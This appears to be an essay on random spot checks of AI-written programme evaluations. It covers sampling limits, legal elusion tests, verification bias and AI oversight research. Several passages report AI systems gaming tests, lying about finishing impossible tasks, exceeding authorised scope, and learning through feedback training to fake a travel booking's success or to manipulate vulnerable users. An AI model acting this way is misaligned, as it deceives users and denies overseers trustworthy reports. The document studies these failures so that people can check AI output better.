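A ministry that uses an AI model over the internet may not know when the model has changed. The provider could save money by answering some requests with a smaller model, or by running the advertised one with less precise arithmetic. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a random audit designed to catch this. The provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its full model, which commits it to that model without revealing how the model is built. With each answer, it also sends a fingerprint of the numerical scores from which the model chose its words. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and demands a proof only after receiving the answer. The provider must then recompute the scores with the full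 model and prove how far they are from the recorded ones. Honest rounding produces small gaps, while a cheaper model produces many more large ones.

A proof takes 400 to 900 times as long to compute as the answer, so proving every answer is impractical. Guo and colleagues argue that a sample is enough because cheating is profitable only if the provider does it often. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. In their worked example, a proof exposes 1% of the dishonest answers and never accuses an honest one. Each audited query then exposes the provider with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the chance that N audited queries all fail to expose it is 0.999ᴺ. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 queries. The rule of three gives the same number, 3/0.001, and this sample size is enough whether the provider handles a million requests a day or a billion.

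The researchers measured higher detection rates than the example needs. The test flagged at least 1.3% of answers computed with less precise arithmetic and more than 40% of those from a smaller model. Honest answers triggered no false alarms in the experiments, but a few thousand queries can't establish a rate as low as 1 in 100,000, so the researchers estimated it with a statistical model of extreme values. As a precaution, they would allow up to three alarms a day before rejecting the provider. At 3,000 audits a day, a provider that cheats on 10% of requests would still have at least a 30% chance of failing on any given day and would almost certainly fail within a month.

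The chance of catching the provider depends heavily on the worked example's 10% cheating rate. If the provider cheats on only 0.1% of requests, the same 3,000 queries expose it about 3% of the time. A passed audit is evidence only that the advertised model wrote the answers, and that model can still misread a table. The audit would help show that this month's evaluations come from the same model as those the ministry checked.

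### A small lean in every report

Reviewers who record the size and direction of each gap can catch a small error that runs through every report. The smallest error they can catch depends on the number of checks and how much the gaps vary.

Suppose the figures are noisy because many programmes are small. The gap between an evaluation's figure and the payroll figure has a standard deviation, or typical size, of 10 percentage points, and the ministry tolerates gaps of up to 15. Suppose the AI system also leans upward, so that its figures are on average 2 points too high. If the ministry records the gap for each of the 300 checked evaluations, with its sign, the average gap has a standard error of

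10/√300 ≈ 0.58 points.

The lean is about 3.5 times that size, and the usual 95% test would detect it in about 93 of 100 samples.

A pass/fail test would almost certainly miss the lean. If the gaps follow a bell curve, 13.4% of the evaluations fall outside the 15-point tolerance without the lean and 14.1% with it. In a sample of 300, that is about 40 failures versus 42, and chance alone typically shifts the count by about six. The ministry would need about 23,000 pass/fail checks to detect the lean as reliably, more than twice the number of evaluations it has.

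Random sampling works well here because the lean affects every sampled report, whereas a rare error affects few or none. Comparing each evaluation with the payroll figure for the same programme also helps. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two AI models, using the difference in their scores on each question. Suppose the ministry instead compared the average of 300 evaluations with the average payroll figure for 300 other programmes. If true employment rates vary between programmes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, and an apparent lean of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

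Even with measured gaps, the ministry can't say much about small groups. In the region with 12 checked evaluations, the standard error is 2.9 points, so the ministry would probably miss a 2-point lean confined to that region.

### Claims and reports

So far each evaluation has contained a single figure to check, but most reports make many claims, and the ministry can sample either claims or whole reports. Suppose each evaluation makes 50 factual claims, or 500,000 in the batch. Checking a claim is much quicker than checking a report, so the ministry picks 300 claims at random and finds them all correct. It can conclude that at most about 1% of the claims are wrong.

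Even if only 1% of claims are wrong, far more than 1% of reports may contain an error. If the errors are independent, the chance that a report of 50 claims has none is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of the reports, almost 4,000, would contain at least one. This figure depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. One per cent of 500,000 claims is 5,000 wrong claims, which could fill 100 reports completely or appear singly in 5,000 reports, so the share of reports with an error could be anywhere from 1% to 50%.

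Counting claims instead of reports can make the limit too low. Suppose the ministry checks every claim in 300 randomly chosen reports, each with 50 claims, and finds all 15,000 correct. Applying the rule of three to 15,000 claims would give a limit of 0.02%. But the ministry sampled whole reports, and could easily have missed 100 reports in which every claim was wrong. Unless it knows something about how errors are spread, it cannot claim a limit below 1% for either claims or reports.

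Checking single claims may still be the better choice for an official who wants to know how often the AI system gets a fact wrong, but it doesn't save work if whole reports need to be free of errors. To show that at most 1% of reports contain an error, the ministry would have to show that at most 0.02% of claims are wrong, even if errors are independent. That would take about 15,000 clean checks, as many claims as there are in 300 full reports.

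## When errors are rare but serious

Even if a sample of 300 contains no errors, up to about 100 evaluations could still be wrong, and the rule of three ignores how serious each error is. An evaluation that is off by six points counts as one wrong report, and so does one that persuades the ministry to expand a programme that finds work for hardly anyone. The optimist's third premise, that serious errors are common enough for some to appear in the sample, fails if such errors are rare.

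### Three rare errors

Suppose that exactly one of the 10,000 evaluations is disastrously wrong. It covers a large retraining scheme that takes 2% of the national training budget, and it gives the share of trainees in work as 70% when the true figure is 20%. The chance that this evaluation is among the 300 checked is 300/10,000, or 3%, so the reviewers will probably never see the error.

Now suppose that one district's employment office codes "yes" as "no" in its follow-up survey, which makes all 40 of its evaluations wrong. A sample of 300 contains 1.2 of them on average, but the chance that it contains none is about

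(1 − 0.004)³⁰⁰ ≈ 30%.

A clean sample is still some evidence against such a cluster. An official who put the chance of a cluster at 10% before the check should lower it to about 3%. Whether 3% is low enough depends on what the ministry is about to do in that district.

Finally, suppose the ministry wants to show that disastrous evaluations occur at a rate below 1 in 10,000. It needs about 30,000 clean checks by the 3/n bound, three times as many evaluations as the batch holds. It could pool three years of evaluations only if the AI system and the forms stayed the same throughout. Within this year's batch, a rate below 1 in 10,000 means no disastrous evaluations, and the ministry would have to check 9,500 to have a 95% chance of catching a single one. At 10 hours a check, this would take one official more than 50 years.

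| Serious errors in the batch | Chance that 300 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 74% | about 2,590 |
| 40 | 30% | about 720 |
| 100 | 5% | about 290 |

### When an institution can afford to miss some

Missing a few errors is acceptable when the stakes are low. In his work on training AI to do what people intend, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may do badly on unfamiliar cases for a while, but its developers can retrain it on those cases before the losses add up to much.

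He also stated the condition mathematically. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can correct it, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people intend, within a constant multiple of

ρk√T.

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision halves when the number of decisions quadruples. The limit is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before a correction, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove such a limit for simple training problems. For neural networks, Christiano argued only that it was reasonable to expect something similar.

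The ministry can use the same quantities. Suppose officials act on 50 evaluations a week, and eight weeks pass between the first faulty evaluation and the repair of its cause. Then k is 400. If each evaluation concerns an ordinary programme with a ten-thousandth of the budget, the ministry may wrongly renew programmes worth up to 4% of its budget, and it can reverse those decisions the next year. A mistake about the retraining scheme would cost 200 times as much as a mistake about one of these. If officials renew every contract in the week the evaluations arrive, k is 10,000, and no repair can come before the renewals.

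Ranking the themes in a public consultation meets the condition, since one wrong label among tens of thousands hardly affects the ranking. Using the evaluations to decide which providers to telephone first also meets it. Closing a town's only welding course does not if the instructors will have left before anyone finds the mistake. Approving a bridge based on an AI-written safety analysis does not meet it either. For some uses, the answer depends on whose interests we consider. One misled job-seeker barely affects the ministry's results, but may have given up a job to take the course.

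Christiano warned that low-stakes settings can still go badly wrong. He imagined a world where safeguards forced any big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous harm there if people couldn't understand what the steps added up to. For example, the ministry's AI system might slightly favour providers whose caseworkers write tidy notes. If 1% of the budget moved to those providers each year, a fifth of it would have moved after 20 years, even though no single renewal looked wrong. Checks against payroll records could reveal the bias, but officials who only read the evaluations would probably approve every step.

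### A discard pile that is 99% clean

American lawyers have long searched for rare but important items. In the elusion test described earlier, they look for relevant documents in a random sample of those their software discarded.

Suppose the software sorts 100,000 documents, selects 1,000, all of them relevant, and discards 99,000. If 1% of the discarded documents are relevant, it has missed 990. Lawyers call the share of relevant documents found the recall, which here is

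1,000/(1,000 + 990) ≈ 50%.

Only 1% of the discarded documents are relevant, but they make up half of all the relevant documents. Finding nothing relevant in a sample of 300 discarded documents would not rule this out. To show that recall is at least 90%, the lawyers would have to show that the software missed no more than 111 relevant documents, which would take about 2,600 checks that all find nothing relevant. The ministry could make the same mistake. If software flagged 100 evaluations as wrong and 300 random checks of the other 9,900 found no errors, nearly 100 wrong evaluations could remain, and the software might have caught only about half.

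The test is more informative when the software has found many relevant documents and the discard pile holds few. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 discarded ones. With 95% confidence, the pile holds between 60 and 810 relevant documents, so recall is between 83% and 99%. The calculation assumes the reviewers judge every sampled document correctly.

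Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, are more sceptical. They object to vendors advertising a margin of error of five percentage points for a sample of 385 documents, or two points for 2,400. Recall depends only on the relevant documents, so its margin of error is several times larger. In the example above, a sample of 385 documents from the whole collection would include about eight relevant ones, and recall would be estimated from those eight. Grossman and Cormack conclude that such samples "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success".

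In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, the 2023 patent case mentioned earlier, the plaintiff read 2,397 documents from a discard pile of about 660,000 and found two relevant ones, according to the law firm Sidley. That rate, about 0.08%, implies some 530 relevant documents in the pile. At the defendant's request, the plaintiff then ran another search and found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. A further search found 18 more.

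This raised doubts about the test, but the sample had done about as well as a random sample could. A random sample of that size misses all of 28 particular documents about 90% of the time, and the 46 documents from the two searches were less than a tenth of the expected 530. A large number of missing documents had looked negligible because it was expressed as a low percentage.

### Documents lost elsewhere

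An elusion test can't find relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. In a common workflow, software keeps sending reviewers the documents it ranks as most likely to be relevant, updates the ranking based on their decisions, and stops when few relevant ones turn up. Lawyers then sample only the documents that nobody read, and assume that the reviewers judged the rest correctly.

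ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows with a hypothetical collection of five million documents how far off this can be:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

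If the lawyers sample only the unread documents, they estimate recall as 250,000/330,000, or 76%. If they sample all three groups, the estimate is 225,000/605,000, or 37%. Human reviewers had read and rejected most of the missing documents.

The article's author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests, but he also cites measurements from real reviews. In the instances he lists from a 2024 study by Grossman, Cormack and three colleagues, the elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In the worst instance, the elusion test gave a recall of 91%, while sampling all the groups gave 55%. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported a review in which the elusion test gave a recall of 100%. An expert who judged a random sample from the whole collection, without seeing the earlier decisions, estimated recall at 64%.

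Some of this gap may consist of documents whose relevance people would dispute. Grossman and Cormack say that if one expert sorted an entire collection and a second expert judged the results independently, recall would be about 65%, because experts disagree about relevance. Redgrave's 64% may therefore be close to what careful human reviewers achieve. It still undermines the 100% figure, which was correct only for the sampled discards.

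A better design samples every group, including the documents that search terms removed before the software saw them, because losses compound across stages. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, search terms find 70% of the relevant documents, the software finds 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of the remainder, which leaves 42%. Reviewers of the sample should not know the earlier classifications, because they may repeat them. Courts in two large cases, over sexual assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin prices, rejected proposals to rely on an elusion test alone and required samples from all three groups in the table.

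### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), a federal court in California had to decide whether one side could demand such figures from an opponent that used generative AI. Premium subscribers were suing LinkedIn for monopolising its market. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that LinkedIn planned to run 25 search strings over the files of 19 people. Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, would then make the final decision on which of the resulting documents were relevant, and staff would check samples from each category of its decisions.

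The subscribers asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the search strings and have the tool examine all the files. They also wanted LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool. She refused both requests. The files of two of the 19 people came to about 800 gigabytes, and the subscribers had not shown that the search strings were too narrow, though she told the two sides to discuss them. In deciding the disclosure request, she treated the tool as "a form of Technology Assisted Review", the courts' term for document-sorting software. An existing order required the parties to disclose that they were using such software, and LinkedIn had done so. To get more, the subscribers had to point to a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn handed over. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity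 aiR Denied* (2026), they pointed only to the number of documents going to the tool, 204,444, and she found that argument insufficient.

Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final judgements of relevance. Andrew Peck is the retired judge who in 2012 wrote the first court opinion approving document-sorting software. He notes that the subscribers never challenged the use of AI for those judgements. The court therefore did not need to rule on the tool's accuracy.

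Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, welcomes the decision, arguing that lawyers classify documents and validate the results in the same way whichever software they use. It is right about the statistics, since an elusion test works the same way on any discard pile, but that doesn't help the side that never sees the results. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the party handing over documents has the data to measure elusion. The subscribers needed evidence of a gap before they could get the figures most likely to reveal one. LinkedIn's own samples, as it described them, could not reveal relevant documents that the search strings had already removed.

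The decision binds no other court, and some disputes have ended differently. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018) describes a case in which the court ordered an elusion test although the defendants called it too burdensome. In another recent California case, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the two sides agreed in advance to share their AI prompts and elusion rates and to let the receiving side sample documents excluded by search terms, according to ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026). If the AI company carries out the spot checks, the ministry would likewise be wise to write access to the results into the contract.

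### From one error to its cause

An optimist can reply that the ministry needs to draw only one of the 40 wrong evaluations from the district with the miscoded survey, and a sample of 300 contains at least one about 70% of the time. A reviewer who sees 26% in the evaluation and 74% in the payroll records may suspect that someone has swapped the answers. The reviewer can then open the survey file, confirm the mistake and correct the other 39 evaluations.

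The reply holds when errors share a cause that investigators can recognise from a single case and the ministry's records let them find the other cases. They may need a few more checks to be sure of the cause. If the district also received a new form that year, the reviewer could check five more of its evaluations and five from other districts with the same form. These ten targeted checks would take 100 hours and would probably show whether the district or the form was the cause, whereas another ten random checks would most likely include none of the district's evaluations.

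*Deal Genius* shows that a targeted search can be much more efficient than random sampling. The plaintiff found 28 relevant documents with one query. A random sample would have needed about 67,000 documents to have a 95% chance of including even one of them.

Investigation fails if the AI system occasionally invents a figure for no traceable reason, or if the institution corrects the one bad report and looks no further. It also needs a first error to start from, and in the 30% of samples that miss the district entirely, nobody has a reason to open the survey file. The reply doesn't help at all with the retraining scheme, because the disastrous evaluation is the only one of its kind.

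### Checking more where more is at stake

The ministry could have made sure it checked the retraining scheme by taking the scheme's size into account. Financial auditors do this with large balances, commonly by sampling dollars instead of accounts. The auditor lists the balances with a running total, picks a random dollar from the first 100,000, and checks the balances that contain that dollar and every 100,000th dollar after it. A $50,000 balance then has a 50% chance of being checked, and any balance of $100,000 or more is certain to be checked.

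With 300 checks, the ministry would pick points in its budget spaced 1/300 of the total apart. The retraining scheme takes 2% of the budget, so its chance of selection rises from 3% to 100%. If the checks found no errors, the ministry could now say that programmes with wrong evaluations receive at most about 1% of the money, whatever share of the evaluations they make up.

The ministry could also give programmes with more trainees a higher chance of being checked. In an earlier example, 9,800 programmes had 50 trainees each, 200 had 1,000 each, and the evaluations of all 200 large programmes were wrong. A simple random sample of 300 programmes would include about six of the large ones. If the ministry instead picked every 2,300th trainee from the full list of 690,000 and checked that person's programme, it would check about 87 large programmes, but each small programme's chance of being checked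 would fall from 3% to about 2%.

This works only if the ministry knows the stakes before it draws the sample. Budgets and enrolments are reasonable guides, but they can be wrong. If a clerical error records a programme at a tenth of its real size, its chance of being checked also falls to a tenth of what it should be. Stakes can also change later. The evaluation of a 12-person pilot course may seem unimportant until a minister decides to copy the course nationwide. Lawyers find it even harder to judge the stakes in advance, because the email that decides a case may look like thousands of others until someone reads it.

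When officials can foresee a decision, such as closing a course or expanding a pilot, the ministry can require a full check of the evaluation behind it before they act, instead of relying on a sample. Each full check takes 10 hours. If the ministry does this consistently, the remaining uses of evaluations come closer to Christiano's low-stakes condition, and random checks suit those uses better. The evaluations of the courses for taxi drivers and market gardeners would still be a problem, because it may be impossible to check them fully, even when a lot depends on the result.

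## When errors gather in the cases that are hardest to check

The courses for taxi drivers and market gardeners also cast doubt on the optimist's second premise, that the evaluations in the sample represent the rest of the batch. A random draw makes the selected evaluations representative, but the ministry learns only from those its reviewers manage to check. Reviewers can also complete a check and miss the error, so the errors that remain after repeated rounds of checking and correction tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

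### Sixty evaluations without a verdict

Suppose the ministry draws 300 evaluations at random. Its reviewers check 240 and find three errors, but they can't check the other 60. Some of these cover courses for the self-employed, some come from providers that closed without leaving usable enrolment lists, and in others many of the trainees have moved abroad.

Leaving out the 60 that could not be checked gives an error rate of 3/240, or 1.25%, but that rate applies only to the checkable part of the batch. Drawing 60 replacements brings the number of completed checks back to 300, but the replacements also come from the checkable part, so checking them provides no evidence about the rest.

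If all 60 are right, the error rate in the sample is 3/300, or 1%. If all 60 are wrong, it is 63/300, or 21%. In general, if reviewers draw n reports, find e errors and leave u reports unchecked, the error rate in the sample lies between

e/n and (e + u)/n.

If we also allow for luck in the draw, the error rate in the whole batch could be as high as about 25%, at 95% confidence. The width of the range is u/n, the share of the draw that went unchecked, so a larger sample doesn't narrow it if the same share goes unchecked. With 3,000 draws and 600 unchecked evaluations, the range would still be 20 points wide.

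Most of the batch goes unchecked in any spot check, and there the random draw makes the worst case improbable. It can't do the same for the 60, because missing records, not chance, determined which evaluations they were. To narrow the range, the ministry has to assume something about them:

| If the unchecked evaluations are wrong | Errors expected among the 60 | Error rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|
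| never | 0 | 1% |
| as often as the checked ones | 0.75 | 1.25% |
| ten times as often as the checked ones | 7.5 | 3.5% |
| half the time | 30 | 11% |
| always | 60 | 21% |

Leaving out the 60 amounts to choosing the second row without saying so. The PCAOB's sampling standard is closer to the last row. Under it, an auditor testing a control should ordinarily count a selected item that can't be examined as a failure.

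### Verification bias

Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. To find out what share of cancers a blood test detects, they need biopsies, but doctors are reluctant to biopsy people whose blood test was negative.

Suppose 1,000 people take a cancer test, and 100 of them have cancer. The test is positive for 60 of the 100 and for 90 healthy people. Doctors biopsy all 150 people with positive results but only one in ten of the 850 with negative results. They find 60 cancers among the positives and 4 among the negatives, so the test seems to detect 60/64, or 94%, of cancers, when it actually detects 60%.

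The researchers can correct this by counting each of the 4 cancers ten times, which gives 60/100. The correction is valid only if, among people with negative results, the doctors' choice of whom to biopsy was unrelated to who had cancer. Statisticians would then call the absent biopsies "missing at random", given the test result.

The ministry would need to make a similar assumption, that among evaluations recorded with the same region, size and type of course, those that reviewers couldn't check are wrong exactly as often as those they could. The 240 completed checks can't test this assumption, because they include none of the uncheckable evaluations.

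Errors may be more common in the cases that are hardest to check. A former trainee with a taxi licence but no car yet may or may not tell the survey that they are working, while an employee's answer is usually clear. A provider that exaggerates its results is also less likely to be caught where nobody can look them up, just as tax evasion is more common where there is no independent record of the income.

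### Errors that survive correction

Reviewers know which 60 evaluations they failed to check, but not which errors they overlooked in the other 240. The share of errors they overlook can rise even as the AI system improves.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 evaluations are wrong. In 400 of them, the figure plainly disagrees with the payroll records, and reviewers catch 90% of these errors. In the other 100, the AI system has added a false note to explain the gap, such as a claim that the missing trainees are now self-employed. Reviewers usually accept these notes and catch only 10% of the errors. The AI company then fixes the causes of the errors that reviewers reported, which removes nearly all the plain errors and none of the others.

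| | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain errors | 400 | 20 |
| Errors with a false explanation | 100 | 100 |
| All wrong evaluations | 500 | 120 |
| Share that reviewers would catch | 74% | 23% |
| Errors found in 300 checks, on average | 11.1 | 0.8 |

The number of wrong evaluations has fallen by 76%, but reviewers find 92% fewer errors, so the improvement looks larger than it is. An official who adjusts for missed errors using the reviewers' old catch rate of 74% would estimate that 38 evaluations are still wrong, when the true number is 120.

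Training can make this worse. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers. If raters accept false explanations, training will make such explanations more common, and the 100 errors could become 200.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes this argument about AI safety research, which Leike and others favour handing over to AI. It argues that much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a model's behaviour in tests shows about how it will behave in use. A model that learns from flawed judgements will make systematic mistakes, and the people who later review its work are likely to share the flaws.

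People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot. Training favours work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain will resemble those that judges overlook. AI agents also make mistakes that a person rarely would, and reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might store a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model that it is being tested. In future, some research may depend on concepts that people can't follow at all. The volume of AI-written work could also make reviewers hurry.

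Raters only have to reject unexplained gaps more often than explained ones for the ministry's AI system to end up writing false notes. None of this requires an intent to deceive, and Bowkis and colleagues explicitly set deliberate sabotage aside.

The argument depends on reviewers being much better at catching some kinds of error than others. If they caught 74% of every kind, fixing the errors they reported would not change the detection rate. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of the errors in today's AI-written research are fairly easy to catch, and they worry mainly about harder work in the future. They also note that in most fields later experiments expose what reviewers missed. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Someone who wrongly concludes that a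 powerful AI system is safe may have less time to discover the mistake.

### Tasks that nobody could complete

Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models produce misleading work. It comes from evaluations with impossible programming tasks, where the only honest response is to report failure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the automatic tests that grade the code 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing its task in 29% of samples.

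An explicit instruction not to cheat reduced Claude's rate to 12.5%. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published it in its safety report on the model. It was a sharp rise from 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, but Apollo saw no deception by GPT-5.5 in its other tests of covert behaviour. Such rates also depend heavily on what the graders count as deception. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, which covers an older model, reports that a stricter definition cut the rate on the impossible programming task from 57% to 2.1%.

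Some of the ministry's evaluations are impossible tasks too. If two thirds of the people who took a taxi-driving course never answered the follow-up survey, the provider's files don't show what share of them are in work, and the evaluation should leave that figure blank. If the AI system supplies a figure anyway, it is likely to be wrong, and the reviewer has no records to check it against. Missing evidence can therefore make a report harder to write correctly as well as harder to check.

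Newer models have a mixed record. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 in programming work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 did something users would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 real programming tasks. OpenAI's examples included making up research results. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it described a new test with difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, exceeded its authorised scope in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

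This suggests that developers can almost eliminate a failure once they can measure it. OpenAI based the test on a known incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so a perfect score is weak evidence about failures that nobody has yet thought to test for.

### What training on approval can teach

Two experiments from 2024 directly tested whether training on people's approval produces errors that people miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an automatic judge to imitate human ratings and then trains the model to score well with that judge. They hired 35 people to assess answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to assess computer programs, with ten minutes per program.

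After the model was trained, these reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its work, depending on the set-up, but the work was hardly more correct. In one set-up, they accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%, and in another their acceptance rate for wrong programs rose by 18 points. The model had learned to invent evidence or quote the story selectively. Its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few simple tests that reviewers tended to write.

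A later re-examination casts doubt on much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The automatic judge never saw the stories. The model could hardly learn to be right, so it could improve its score only by being persuasive. When the researchers gave a newer model and the judge the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human review. They still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial products trained on users' feedback.

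The corrected experiment is encouraging for evaluations that reviewers can check, because a model can win approval by being right when the judge has the facts. The original set-up, where neither the model nor the judge had the facts, is closer to the evaluations of the taxi-driving courses, but the evidence from it is fragile. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again and kept the newer model, the model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose.

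Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one scenario the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another it acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. It learned to recognise these users from hints about their personality, encouraged their habits, and gave everyone else suitable advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. Extra safety training, or using an AI judge to filter the training data, helped in some scenarios but led to subtler manipulation in others.

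The users were language models instructed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what such training can produce but not how often it does so in practice. A random spot check of 300 therapy conversations would include about six with vulnerable users, and a reviewer who read those six would probably notice something wrong. For the travel bookings, reading any number of conversations would not help, because each would look like a success, and the reviewer would have to check with the airline instead.

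### From easy cases to hard ones

An optimist can reply that a system that does good work where people can check it probably does so elsewhere too. The carelessness behind visible errors may also cause hidden ones, so fixing the first could reduce the second. We judge people in much the same way. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a detective who judges the suspect as well as the alibi, believing the story because it is detailed and consistent and because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent it.

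Carlsmith suggests a way to test whether good work carries over to problems people can't check. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also cope with level 3. The test is no use if the model deliberately behaves well only where people can check, so developers would have to rule that out separately.

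How much we need to rely on such tests depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith distinguishes research that experiments or mathematical proofs can test from "conceptual" research, which people can assess only by thinking and arguing about it. Physicists and biologists have a good record of settling their disagreements, while those in philosophy, long-range forecasting and some political debates can persist indefinitely. He is therefore fairly optimistic about automating experimental research on AI safety and most worried about the conceptual kind. He hopes AI could first do a great deal of experimental research, including on how well good behaviour carries over, which would help people decide when to trust its conceptual work.

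The ministry's evaluations may contain both kinds of claim. The share of trainees in work has a true value, even where no record of it exists. If an evaluation also recommends closing the welding course and teaching social care instead, payroll records can't show what would have happened otherwise.

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, because people can't directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task if they can't judge performance on it. They argue that readers can judge writing quite reliably, so developers could train that skill directly. The quality of AI writing therefore may not show that skills spread from checkable tasks to vaguer ones, as some people believe. To predict performance at level 3, we would need either a well-tested theory of how skills carry over or a better way to judge level 3 itself.

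The most extensive recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. The agents could see their scores on three to five tests per failure, and the researchers kept one further test for each failure hidden.

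For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly to conversations of one to five turns in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. The improvement did not carry over when the agents worked with only one visible test, so the variety of the checks seems to have mattered.

The researchers also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that an AI monitor caught when it searched the records, so the true rate may be higher. None of the methods the researchers reported came from the cheating attempts.

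In Carlsmith's terms, this is success at level 2. The researchers could score the agents with tests the agents couldn't see. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, citing Bowkis and colleagues.

The ministry could run a similar test on ordinary courses, whose figures it can check against payroll records. It would give the AI system only the former trainees' own reports, which is all the system has for the taxi drivers. If the resulting figures came close to the payroll figures, the ministry would have some reason to trust its figures for the self-employed. It would still have to assume that self-employed people describe a month without customers as accurately as employees describe a month without a job.

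### Testing where errors concentrate

Auditors can also search the completed checks for signs that errors gather in certain kinds of report. But if they compare enough groups, one of them will have a high error rate by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, designed a procedure called JANUS to guard against this. Applied to the ministry, it would work as follows:

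1. Before looking at any errors, the auditors list yes/no properties of the evaluations, such as "fewer than half of the trainees answered the survey". They divide the checked evaluations into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. In the discovery set, they calculate the "lift" of each property, which is the error rate of the evaluations that have it minus the error rate of those that don't.
3. They repeatedly shuffle the yes/no labels among the evaluations. The shuffled properties, called decoys, have no real connection with the errors, so their lifts show how large a difference chance can produce.
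4. They use the decoys to set a threshold, and keep the properties whose lift, in either direction, is at least that large.
5. They recalculate the lifts in the holdout set, and report a property only if the same group again has the higher error rate, by at least ten percentage points.

To set the threshold, suppose there are L properties and K decoys, and that R properties and D decoys pass a proposed threshold. The estimated share of false discoveries is

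(L/K) × D/R.

With 10 properties and 200 decoys, if 6 properties and 10 decoys pass a threshold, the estimate is (10/200) × 10/6, or about 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%.

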